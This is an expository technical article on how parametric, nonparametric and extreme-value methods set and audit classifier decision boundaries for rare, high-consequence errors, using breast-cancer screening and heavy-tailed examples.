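# Parametric and nonparametric decision boundaries for auditing classifiers on rare, high-consequence inputs

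## What an audit of rare, costly errors has to measure

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. When the two labels are "dangerous" and "harmless", most classifiers compute a numerical score for the input and flag it as dangerous if the score is above a threshold. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. Auditing a classifier means finding out how often it errs and how serious the consequences are.

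An auditor can estimate the rate of common errors by counting them on a test set. Rare errors are harder to measure because a test set of ordinary size may contain none. One option is to assume that the data follow a known distribution, usually a Gaussian, and calculate the error rate from it. Another is to assume no distribution and accept the limited conclusions that counts can support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other extreme values, is a compromise between the two because it models only the tail of the data.

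Breast-cancer screening is a good running example because a missed cancer is rare and has serious consequences. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI arm, software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the others to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. We can treat the software and radiologists together as a single classifier that either recalls a woman for further tests or does not.

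This classifier can err in two ways. Its false negative rate is the share of truly dangerous cases that it fails to flag, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Medical papers usually report the complements, sensitivity and specificity. For the AI arm, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, so the false negative rate was 19.5% and the false positive rate 1.5%. (Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds count as misses.)

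Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, a retrospective study of women whom radiologists had already recalled, software scored each suspicious lesion from 0 to 95. Dismissing lesions that scored below 1 would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

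### Why average accuracy hides the question

The usual summary of a classifier is its overall error rate, the probability that its label differs from the true one. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, call this the 0–1 risk, and standard training methods try to make it small. Write π for the share of dangerous cases, α for the false negative rate and β for the false positive rate. Then

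overall error rate = πα + (1 − π)β.

When π is tiny, α has little effect on the overall error rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the AI arm of MASAI, the programme detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55. That puts π at about 0.8%. The overall error rate was 1.6%, for an accuracy of 98.4%. A rule that recalled nobody would be 99.2% accurate, even though it would miss every cancer.

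Costs reverse that ranking. If N women attend, a missed cancer costs c₁ and an unnecessary recall costs c₀, the expected total cost is

N × [πα c₁ + (1 − π)β c₀].

At the trial's rates, a million screenings produce about 1,550 missed cancers and 14,900 unnecessary recalls. Recalling nobody would produce 7,950 missed cancers and no recalls. The programme therefore does less harm than recalling nobody if one missed cancer is more harmful than about 2.3 unnecessary recalls, and few people would dispute that it is.

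Costs also determine where the boundary should lie. Here, an input's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the input is given cancer than given no cancer. Total cost is lowest when the classifier flags exactly those inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)c₀ / (πc₁). With equal costs and the trial's π, a recall would lower total cost only if the mammogram's likelihood ratio exceeded about 125. If a missed cancer costs as much as 100 unnecessary recalls, the threshold falls to about 1.25.

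Even a very low rate can produce a large total when a system is used often enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the total at 1.2 million people. A detector that missed 1% of them would miss 12,000 people a week.

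False alarms scale up in the same way. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, equals π(1 − α) / [π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β]. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applied this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, one detector used alone has a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high has a precision of 0.13. A balanced test set would not reveal that most of the ensemble's alerts would be false at this prevalence.

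### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" covers three situations, and they leave an auditor with quite different data.

A rare class is a label with few examples. The AI arm of MASAI had about 53,000 women but only some 420 cancers. Sensitivity is estimated from the cancers alone, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 76.4% to 84.2%, while the interval for specificity, which is estimated from the many women without cancer, runs from 98.4% to 98.6%. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the target false negative rate is below 1/N₁, where N₁ is the number of dangerous examples available. One of its datasets has 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions. That is far too few frauds to verify a target of one miss in 10,000 by counting, and even a modest target requires a minimum number of cases to certify.

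An extreme input lies far from the training data, whatever its label. An example is a mammogram with denser tissue than any in the training set. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) treats such inputs as coming from the same distribution as the training data. Each is improbable, but some will eventually occur. The auditor may have a large sample of n inputs, but only the few most extreme carry information about the region far from the data, and possibly none lies inside it. Flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, so their behaviour in that region is arbitrary. The paper gives the example of AI weather models, which generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events.

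A rare failure is an error that a fixed model seldom makes, and the input and its label may both be ordinary. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and so produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. In this setting the auditor can run the model as often as the budget allows, and only the failures are scarce. Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of r takes roughly 1/(r²p) independent runs, or 900,000 runs for p = 10⁻⁵ and an error of one third. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) also estimates that measuring a rate of that size directly takes hundreds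 of thousands of runs. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure mode, and one that is too high can send auditors after the wrong problem.

The three can coincide, as when a cancer shows up on a very unusual mammogram, but their remedies differ. For example, more computing time helps auditors find more failures of a fixed model, but not more cancers.

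### Assuming a family, counting, or modelling the tail

Suppose the auditor has the scores of 400 known cancers and wants the threshold below which only one cancer in 10,000 would fall.

A parametric method assumes the shape of the distribution and estimates a few numbers from the data. If the scores are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold is m − 3.72s. The method uses the data efficiently because all 400 cases help to estimate m and s, including the many in the middle that have nothing to do with missed cancers. But this also means that the middle of the data determines the threshold in the tail, and a sample of 400 has almost no cases 3.72 standard deviations below the mean with which to check whether the Gaussian shape still holds there.

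Nonparametric methods assume no such family and rely on counts, ranks or distances in the sample. Rank-based methods use order statistics, the k-th smallest or largest values, so they can't set a threshold below the lowest of the 400 scores. Gruffaz and colleagues note that a well-known distribution-free method for setting thresholds falls back on this lowest score when the target is below 1/N₁, and that its guarantee then becomes vacuous. With 400 cases and a target of one in 10,000, the lowest score has about a 4% chance of meeting the target.

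A tail-only method keeps the k most extreme observations, with k much smaller than n, and fits a distribution to those alone. It is parametric in the tail and leaves the rest of the distribution unmodeled. Discarding the other observations reduces the effective sample size. The error bounds that Clémençon and Sabourin review for learning from extremes typically shrink like 1/√k, so 100 extremes out of 10,000 observations give an error of order 10%, compared with 1% for an ordinary average over the full sample. Any estimate for a region without data depends on assumptions, and the case for extreme value theory is that its assumption is mild and justified by a theorem.

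### Light and heavy tails

How much a wrong assumption matters depends on how fast probabilities shrink with distance. Under a Gaussian, the density falls like exp(−x²/2), with x in standard deviations. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding x falls like x⁻ᵃ for some exponent a. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes that power laws are peculiar in that the ratio of two tail probabilities depends only on the ratio of the two sizes. Under Zipf's law for cities, where a = 1, places with more than 100,000 inhabitants are a tenth as common as places with more than 10,000, and each further tenfold increase in size makes them ten times rarer.

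The table compares a Gaussian with a power law of exponent 3, scaled so that the two agree at a distance of 3.

| Distance x | Gaussian: chance of exceeding x | Power law: chance of exceeding x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,000 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | about 170,000 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

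Going from 3 to 6 makes the Gaussian event more than a million times rarer and the power-law event eight times rarer. An auditor who checked the fit only out to 3 would have no warning of this difference.

Even when a distribution is Gaussian, uncertainty about its standard deviation can make extreme values much more likely. A calculation in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) multiplies the standard deviation by 1.1 or 0.9 at random, five times. The chance of exceeding 3 original standard deviations rises by a factor of 2.7, the chance of exceeding 5 by 146, and the chance of exceeding 10 by about 10¹².

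Definitions of "heavy-tailed" vary. *Economic Networks* (2022) uses a broad one that includes the log-normal distribution, while *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* reserves the term for power laws with an exponent below 2. From here on, "heavy tail" means a tail that shrinks like a power of distance, with any exponent, because that is the useful meaning for extrapolation.

### Two limit theorems and a formula for extrapolation

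Missed cancers are those with low scores, but the theorems of extreme value theory usually concern large values. We therefore define X as the negative of a cancer's score, so that missed cancers have large values of X.

One theorem concerns the largest of n independent observations. A rescaled average tends to a Gaussian under broad conditions, and rescaled maxima have a counterpart: if their distribution settles down to a non-trivial limit at all, the limit is a generalized extreme value distribution,

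G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }.

Here μ is the location parameter, σ > 0 the scale parameter and ξ the shape parameter. The bracket is set to zero when it is negative. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }.

The other theorem concerns excesses over a high level u. Under the same condition, and with the same ξ, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

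P(X − u > y given X > u) ≈ [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ), for y ≥ 0,

which becomes exp(−y/σ) for ξ = 0. The scale σ now depends on u and differs from the σ for maxima. Engelke and colleagues write γ for ξ.

The sign of ξ carries most of the meaning:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks like x^(−1/ξ). The power law in the table has ξ = 1/3.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is light. The Gaussian and the exponential belong here, and so does the log-normal.
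- If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper end, at u + σ/|ξ|, and no larger value can occur.

Most textbook distributions satisfy the condition, but some, such as the log-normal, approach the limit slowly, so the approximation may still be poor at a level u that a real sample can reach. The formulas also apply to only one number at a time, such as a score, because no comparably small family covers the joint tail of several features.

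Extrapolation takes one more step. Let u be the (n − k)-th smallest of n observations, so that k of them exceed it and P(X > u) is about k/n. Multiplying k/n by the generalized Pareto probability gives the chance of exceeding any higher level. Setting that product equal to a small target probability p and solving for the level gives

x(p) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) × [ (k/(np))^ξ − 1 ],

or u + σ ln(k/(np)) for ξ = 0, with estimates from the k excesses in place of σ and ξ.

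For the 400 cancers, the rule of thumb in Gruffaz and colleagues, k = √N₁, gives k = 20. Suppose u = 3 and σ = 0.5 in some unit of score. For p = 1/10,000, the ratio k/(np) is 500, and the score that one cancer in 10,000 exceeds is 4.4 if ξ = −0.3, 6.1 if ξ = 0, and 12.1 if ξ = 0.3. A maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.22 near zero, so twenty observations cannot reliably distinguish adjacent values of ξ in this list. A larger k would reduce the standard error but would also include cases from the body of the data, where the generalized Pareto form may not hold.

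## How the assumed distribution shapes the boundary far from the data

Class frequencies and the loss assigned to each kind of error set the threshold for an input's likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on how the inputs of each class are distributed. Far from the data, there are no observations from which to estimate those distributions, so the assumed distribution determines where a parametric boundary lies.

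Write f₁ for the density of dangerous inputs and f₀ for the density of harmless ones. The algebra is simpler with logarithms. The best rule flags an input x when

h(x) = log f₁(x) − log f₀(x) > log[(1 − π)c₀ / (πc₁)].

### Gaussian classes

Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in x, but the two quadratic terms are identical and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

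h(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2].

This is linear in x, so the boundary is a point in one dimension, a straight line in two, and a flat surface in higher dimensions. The method is called linear discriminant analysis. If dangerous inputs are rarer, or missing one is less serious, only the constant that h must exceed rises, so the boundary moves parallel to itself. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula that shows this.

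h grows without limit along the direction from μ₀ to μ₁, and each step of μ₁ − μ₀ multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same factor. With a single feature, means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 3, each step is 2 units and the factor is 3.8. At x = 20, ten steps from the midpoint, the ratio is about 617,000. A linear Gaussian rule therefore flags every input beyond some point along this direction, however rare the dangerous class is.

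If the classes have different covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and

h(x) = ½D₀² − ½D₁² + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|).

Here D₁² = (x − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (x − μ₁), and D₀² is the same expression for the harmless class. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far x lies from a class in units of that class's spread. Some anomaly detectors use it directly. The boundary is now a quadratic curve or surface, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

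A quadratic boundary can enclose one class. Suppose harmless inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and dangerous ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 3. If both classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the rule flags everything above 1.49 or below −1.74. With one dangerous input per 1,000 harmless ones, the cut-offs move to 4.1 and −4.4. The rule flags extreme inputs on both sides because the dangerous class has the larger spread, even though its mean lies to the right.

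### The same calculation with a heavy tail

The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has a power-law tail. Its density is proportional to [1 + (x − m)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2), where m is the centre and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, is also the exponent of the tail. When ν = 3, the tail has the same exponent as the power law compared with the Gaussian earlier (ξ = 1/3).

Let harmless inputs follow this distribution around −1 and dangerous ones around +1, with one dangerous input for every 1,000 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is

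f₁(x)/f₀(x) = { [3 + (x + 1)²] / [3 + (x − 1)²] }².

The likelihood ratio peaks at x = 2, where it equals (12/4)² = 9. It then falls to 4.2 at x = 5 and 2.2 at x = 10, and tends to 1. This is because under a power law only the ratio of the distances to the two centres matters far from the data, and there the distances are almost equal. An extreme input is therefore weak evidence for either class, and the probability that it is dangerous approaches the frequency of the dangerous class.

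At equal costs the threshold is 1,000. The ratio never gets close, so the best rule flags nothing.

Suppose an analyst assumes Gaussian classes and has enough data to estimate their means and variances accurately. The means are −1 and +1, and both variances are 3, the variance of a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The resulting rule has h(x) = 2x/3 and flags everything beyond 1.5 × log 1,000, or about 10.4. The true likelihood ratio at that point is 2.1. At x = 20, the Gaussian model gives the dangerous class a probability of 99.8%, but the correct probability is 0.15%.

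The Gaussian model is just as wrong about how often the rule will flag harmless inputs. It puts about 3 in 100 billion of them beyond 10.4, while under the t distribution 7 in 10,000 lie there.

The table repeats the calculation for more expensive misses. The counts are for a population of one million harmless and 1,000 dangerous inputs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold for the likelihood ratio | Best rule flags | Gaussian rule flags | Dangerous inputs the Gaussian rule catches | Its false alarms |
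|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | nothing | x > 10.4 | 1.3 | 730 |
| 100 | 10 | nothing | x > 3.5 | 46 | 10,500 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.93 < x < 4.31 | x > 2.4 | 126 | 21,000 |

When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold of 10 is still just above the peak of 9, so the best policy is to flag nothing. The Gaussian rule produces a loss equivalent to about 106,000 false alarms, compared with 100,000 for never flagging.

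When a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms, the best rule starts to flag inputs, but only in a band around the dangerous class. It catches 503 of the 1,000 dangerous inputs and raises 68,000 false alarms, for a total loss of about 167,000. The Gaussian rule has a loss of about 196,000. It misses the dangerous inputs between 0.93 and 2.4, where flagging brings most of its benefit, and it flags inputs beyond 4.31, where the false alarms outweigh the misses prevented. Once a miss counts as much as more than 1,000 false alarms, the threshold drops below 1 and the best rule flags both tails, including inputs far out on the harmless side.

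If the classes were equally common and the costs equal, the threshold would be 1 and both rules would flag x > 0. A balanced test set would therefore not reveal any problem with the Gaussian rule.

### Several features

The same thing happens with more features. An elliptical distribution is one whose density depends on x only through the Mahalanobis distance from its centre; the Gaussian and the multivariate t are both examples. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Closed-form fractional radial links for elliptical Mahalanobis discriminant analysis*, writes the log likelihood ratio of two such classes as

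h(x) = φ(D₁²) − φ(D₀²) + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|),

where φ is the logarithm of the density as a function of squared distance. For the Gaussian, φ(t) = −t/2, which gives back the quadratic rule. For a t distribution in d dimensions, φ(t) = −½(ν + d) log(1 + t/ν), which grows far more slowly. With two or more features, and apart from some special cases, the Gaussian is the only member of the family for which the quadratic rule is exact.

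If two t-distributed classes have the same degrees of freedom ν and the same scatter matrix, the best rule flags x when (ν + D₀²)/(ν + D₁²) exceeds a constant. For a rare class that constant is above 1, and the flagged region is either empty or the inside of an ellipsoid around the dangerous class. Linear discriminant analysis instead flags an entire half-space, so the two rules disagree about almost all inputs far from the data on the dangerous side.

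As the example above shows, the linear discriminant rule can stop being optimal for elliptical classes when one class is rare. Zabolotnii's proof that the rule is optimal assumes equal scatter matrices, equal class frequencies, and density that falls with distance. *Robust Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation and its Application* (2025) cites earlier research for the broader claim that the rule remains optimal for elliptical classes in general, which the example contradicts.

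The rules differ when the classes have unequal covariances, even if the classes are equally common. In one of Zabolotnii's simulations, the classes follow t distributions with 8 degrees of freedom, and one has three times the scatter of the other. As the training data increase, the error rate of quadratic discriminant analysis levels off about 1.8 percentage points above the minimum possible. With 3 degrees of freedom, the gap is 9.4 points.

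The preprint also compares how well the methods tell calm periods from volatile ones in six daily financial series. A classifier with a flexible φ beat the quadratic rule on oil, the S&P 500 and the yen, the three series whose tails Zabolotnii considers heaviest, and tied on the other three. On oil it improved accuracy by 2.3 to 6.9 points. The classes were of equal size by construction, so these results show ordinary accuracy rather than performance on rare, dangerous inputs. The returns were also too asymmetric to be elliptical.

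*A Spatial-Sign based Direct Approach for High Dimensional Sparse Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2025) notes that there is relatively little research on quadratic discriminant analysis for heavy-tailed data.

A common response to outliers is to estimate the mean and covariance robustly, so that a few extreme observations cannot distort them. In *Robust Generalised Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, Ghosh, SahaRay and colleagues (2020) found that robust estimates greatly improved a generalised quadratic rule on both simulated and real data. Robust estimates protect against contaminated samples, but they do not correct the assumed shape of the tail, and in the example above they make the boundary worse. A standard robust estimate, based on the median distance from the centre, would put the standard deviation at 1.13 instead of 1.73. The Gaussian boundary at equal costs would then move in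 from 10.4 to 4.4, and false alarms would rise from 730 to about 6,100 per million. The large observations were genuine, and only their effect on the variance had kept the boundary farther out.

### When one class has the heavier tail

So far both classes have had the same tail exponent, and the likelihood ratio has approached a constant far from the data. If their scales differ, that constant is not 1. For a single feature with ν = 3, if the dangerous class has twice the scale of the harmless one, the ratio approaches 2³ = 8 in both tails.

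If the two classes' tails have different exponents, the ratio of their densities grows without limit or shrinks to zero far from the data. Suppose the probability of exceeding a large distance r falls like r^(−a₁) for dangerous inputs and r^(−a₀) for harmless ones, in both directions. The ratio of the dangerous density to the harmless one then behaves like a constant times r^(a₀ − a₁). If a₁ is smaller, the classifier labels every input far enough out in either direction as dangerous, however rare dangerous inputs are and whatever the misclassification costs. The class means affect only how far out this happens.

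For example, if the harmless class stays as before and the dangerous class has 2 degrees of freedom instead of 3, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to harmless is roughly |x|/3.3 far from the data. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best rule flags inputs above 25 and below −39, even though the dangerous class is centred on the right. If the harmless class has the heavier tail, the best rule flags nothing beyond some distance.

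An auditor will seldom know which case applies. With only ten extreme observations from a rare class, the standard error of the estimated shape parameter ξ is about 0.4, while the values of ξ for 2 and 3 degrees of freedom differ by only 0.17. There are therefore too few data to settle the comparison that the label of every sufficiently extreme input depends on.

The region far from the data can also affect average accuracy. *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning* (Cannings, Berrett and Samworth, 2017) describes a 2005 result of Hall and Kang on classifiers that estimate each class's density from the data. When the two classes' tails are power laws whose exponents differ by less than one, the tail contributes more avoidable error in large samples than the body of the distribution does. The classification theory for extreme inputs that Engelke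 and colleagues review rules out such dominance by assuming that the frequencies of the two classes stay comparable as inputs become more extreme.

### Nearest neighbours and trees

Nonparametric classifiers avoid choosing a tail, but they still have to label the inputs that lie in it. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label among the k closest training examples. Consider an input at distance t from the origin in the direction of a unit vector u. Its squared distance from a training example xᵢ is

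t² − 2t uᵀxᵢ + |xᵢ|².

The first term is the same for every example, and for large t the second outweighs the third, so the nearest neighbours are the k training examples that lie furthest in the direction u. These stay the nearest as t increases further, so the label no longer changes.

When dangerous inputs are rare, those k examples are usually harmless and the classifier flags nothing far out. With the t-distributed classes above, this is the best policy when both kinds of error are equally bad. If the classes were Gaussian with variance 3, the best rule would instead flag everything beyond 10.4. The largest of a million harmless Gaussian inputs is typically about 7.4, so the classifier would have no examples that far out to learn this from.

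Cannings and colleagues study how much such errors add to the average error rate. They find that with at least five features and light enough tails, most of a nearest-neighbour classifier's avoidable error comes from inputs near the boundary. With fewer features or heavier tails, most of it may come from the tails. In one of their examples, with two features, the avoidable error with n training examples shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/2) overall, although a rate of n^(−2/3) is achievable over any bounded region. The tail in that example is exponential, so the slower rate can occur without a heavy tail.

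Their remedy is to use fewer neighbours where data are sparse, because the k-th neighbour there may be so far away that its label is irrelevant. Their modified classifier estimates the local density from unlabelled inputs, which are often plentiful, and chooses k accordingly. This achieves the best possible rate, up to small factors, but the guarantee concerns average error. The proof has no useful bound on how often the classifier mislabels inputs in the sparsest regions, and relies on few inputs falling there. An auditor of rare, costly errors can't discount those regions just because few inputs fall in them.

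Decision trees behave much like nearest neighbours. A tree compares one feature at a time with a cut-off chosen from the training data. Its outermost cells extend to infinity, so the label stays the same past the last cut-off. A random forest averages many trees, so it levels off too; Engelke and colleagues illustrate this with a forest that fails to extrapolate an extreme quantile. A feature that played no part in the splits has no effect on the label, so an input with an absurd value for that feature can receive the same label as an ordinary input.

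### Neural networks

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Because the number of regions is finite, an input moving outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the log odds between two classes have the form

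t × (w₁ − w₀)ᵀu + constant,

where t is the distance, u the direction, and w₁ and w₀ the network's weights for the two classes in that region. Unless the first term happens to vanish, the log odds go to plus or minus infinity.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for any number of classes, a ReLU network's confidence in a single class tends to 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The only condition is that no linear region of the network gives two classes identical weights. They expect a normally trained network to meet this condition.

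Far from the data, a ReLU network's log odds change linearly with distance, as they do in linear discriminant analysis. This happens without any assumption that the classes are Gaussian, and the network's weights in the outermost region need not be sensibly related to the class means. If the classes were heavy-tailed with the same tail exponent, the true log odds would level off instead.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not solve the problem. It divides all outputs by a constant, so the log odds grow more slowly but still without limit. For the same reason, a rule that abstains when confidence is low will not flag these inputs.

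Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which add up bumps of the form exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²) centred on the training examples. Far from every example all the bumps vanish, and the network gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. They show that the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Kε)],

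where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough.

An even split is a reasonable sign that the network has no information, but it is a poor basis for a decision about a rare class. In the t example, the true probability of danger far from the data is about 1 in 1,000. A radial basis network would estimate it at 1 in 2, and if a miss is worse than a false alarm, a rule based on that estimate would flag every distant input.

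Two methods modify ReLU networks at training time to address overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained on real and noise images and penalised confident predictions on the noise, including on the small perturbation of each noise image that most raised confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, while test error stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the data.

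The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, although networks can still be overconfident on images unlike any they were trained on. The theorem applies more naturally to laboratory measurements, sums of money and other quantities with no fixed ceiling.

### Scores and ROC curves

Auditors often work with a classifier's score and ignore the features behind it. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate β as the threshold varies. With few dangerous cases the observed curve is a coarse staircase, so it is tempting to fit a smooth one. The usual choice, the binormal model, assumes that scores are Gaussian within each class. If the dangerous class has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the harmless class m₀ and s₀, then

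Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) = (m₁ − m₀)/s₁ + (s₀/s₁) Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Two numbers, an intercept and a slope, determine the whole curve, including the part at very low false positive rates where there may be no data.

Under linear discriminant analysis, Gaussian features produce Gaussian scores, because a linear combination of jointly Gaussian features is Gaussian. When the class covariances differ, the scores can be far from Gaussian. *Prudence When Assuming Normality* (Yousef, 2019) gives an example with two features that are Gaussian in each class. One class has means (2, 2), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.2. The other has means (1, 1), variances of 0.3 and a covariance of 0.1. The score is the exact log likelihood ratio, h(x).

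Because the first class is wider in every direction, h is a bowl-shaped function of the features. It cannot fall below about −2.5 but has no upper limit, so both score distributions have only an upper tail. Yousef finds that the scores of the narrower class look more like an exponential distribution than a Gaussian.

The assumed distribution has a large effect on a fitted curve. Here the narrower class represents harmless cases. Its scores have a mean of −1.37 and a standard deviation of 1.03, and a Gaussian with those values would place 14% of them below the minimum possible score. The same Gaussian implies that one harmless case in 10,000 scores above 2.46, but the true share is about 0.7%, roughly 70 times the predicted share. A binormal curve with matching means and variances would predict 61% sensitivity at that threshold, but the actual figure is about 53%.

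Yousef does not recommend abandoning the assumption. When a score combines many features, its distribution is often approximately Gaussian because of the central limit theorem. But that approximation is best in the middle of the distribution and can be poor at a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

With heavy-tailed features, a Gaussian model can also overstate the sensitivity a classifier can achieve. In the t example the likelihood ratio never exceeds 9, so no rule based on this feature can have a sensitivity more than 9 times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, sensitivity is at most 0.09%. The Gaussian model with variance 3 predicts 0.52%, and its ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate keeps rising as the threshold becomes stricter. If there is one dangerous input for every 1,000 harmless ones, at most 9 in 1,009 alerts can be correct, whatever threshold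 is applied to a score computed from this feature.

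## What a fitted linear classifier learns from the tails and from the rare class

Many classifiers use a linear score, α + wᵀx, whose weights are fitted by minimising a loss on training data, without explicitly modelling any densities. Logistic regression, the best-known method of this kind, makes no assumption about how inputs are distributed within each class. But the fitted boundary depends on little more than class means and covariances, as it does in linear discriminant analysis, in two limits. One is when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and the other is when harmless examples vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Both results can fail when the inputs have heavy tails.

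### Why many features can make a score Gaussian

A linear classifier uses an input only through the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. If d is in the hundreds and no single term dominates, the central limit theorem makes this sum roughly Gaussian within each class, even when the features are not. Its mean and variance depend only on the class mean and covariance matrix, so replacing the data with Gaussian data that had the same class means and covariances would leave the error rate about the same. Theorists call this Gaussian universality.

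The classical central limit theorem applies to weights fixed in advance, but here the weights are fitted to the data, and the fit may favour the direction in which the features are least Gaussian. Proofs therefore rely on a one-directional central limit theorem, which requires the score to be nearly Gaussian for every weight vector that the fit could produce. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, note that Gaussian predictions have often matched results on real images, but that one cannot verify the one-directional condition from the data distribution alone.

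### When the variance differs from input to input

Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, studied a simple model that violates the condition. Each input has the form

x = yμ + √Δ z,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), μ and −μ are the class centres, z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and Δ is a variance drawn afresh for each input. All the features of an input share the same Δ, so adding them up does not average it out. However many features there are, the noise in the score remains a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. If Δ follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape a, the mixture is a Student t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom.

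They calculated error rates in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed. They used the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely with the calculated rates. All the data were synthetic.

With the covariance held fixed, heavier tails reduced the test error. The class centres lie about one standard deviation either side of the midpoint between them. At that distance, a classifier with ideal weights would get 15.9% of Gaussian inputs wrong, but only 11.5% of inputs from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance. A few very large values account for much of the t distribution's variance, so a typical input lies closer to its class centre than a typical Gaussian input does.

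Far from the centre, the comparison reverses. Gaussian noise exceeds six standard deviations on a given side about once in a billion inputs, and the t noise about once in 1,900. The t noise also produces a higher average error if the classes are far enough apart. With centres three standard deviations from the midpoint, the error rate is 0.13% for the Gaussian and 0.66% for the t distribution. When Adomaityte and colleagues mixed inputs from a distribution with infinite variance into Gaussian classes, the purely Gaussian classes had the lowest error.

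Heavy tails also change how strongly one should regularise. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty proportional to |w|², which keeps the weights small. For two equally common Gaussian classes, earlier work found that an infinitely strong penalty is best. The weights then shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference between the two sample means, and the label depends only on that direction. With power-law tails, the best penalty is finite and depends on n/d. In the equations for square loss, a factor 1/(1 + vΔ) reduces the influence of inputs with a large variance. Because v falls to zero as the penalty grows, an infinite penalty removes this protection against outliers, which may explain why a finite penalty is better.

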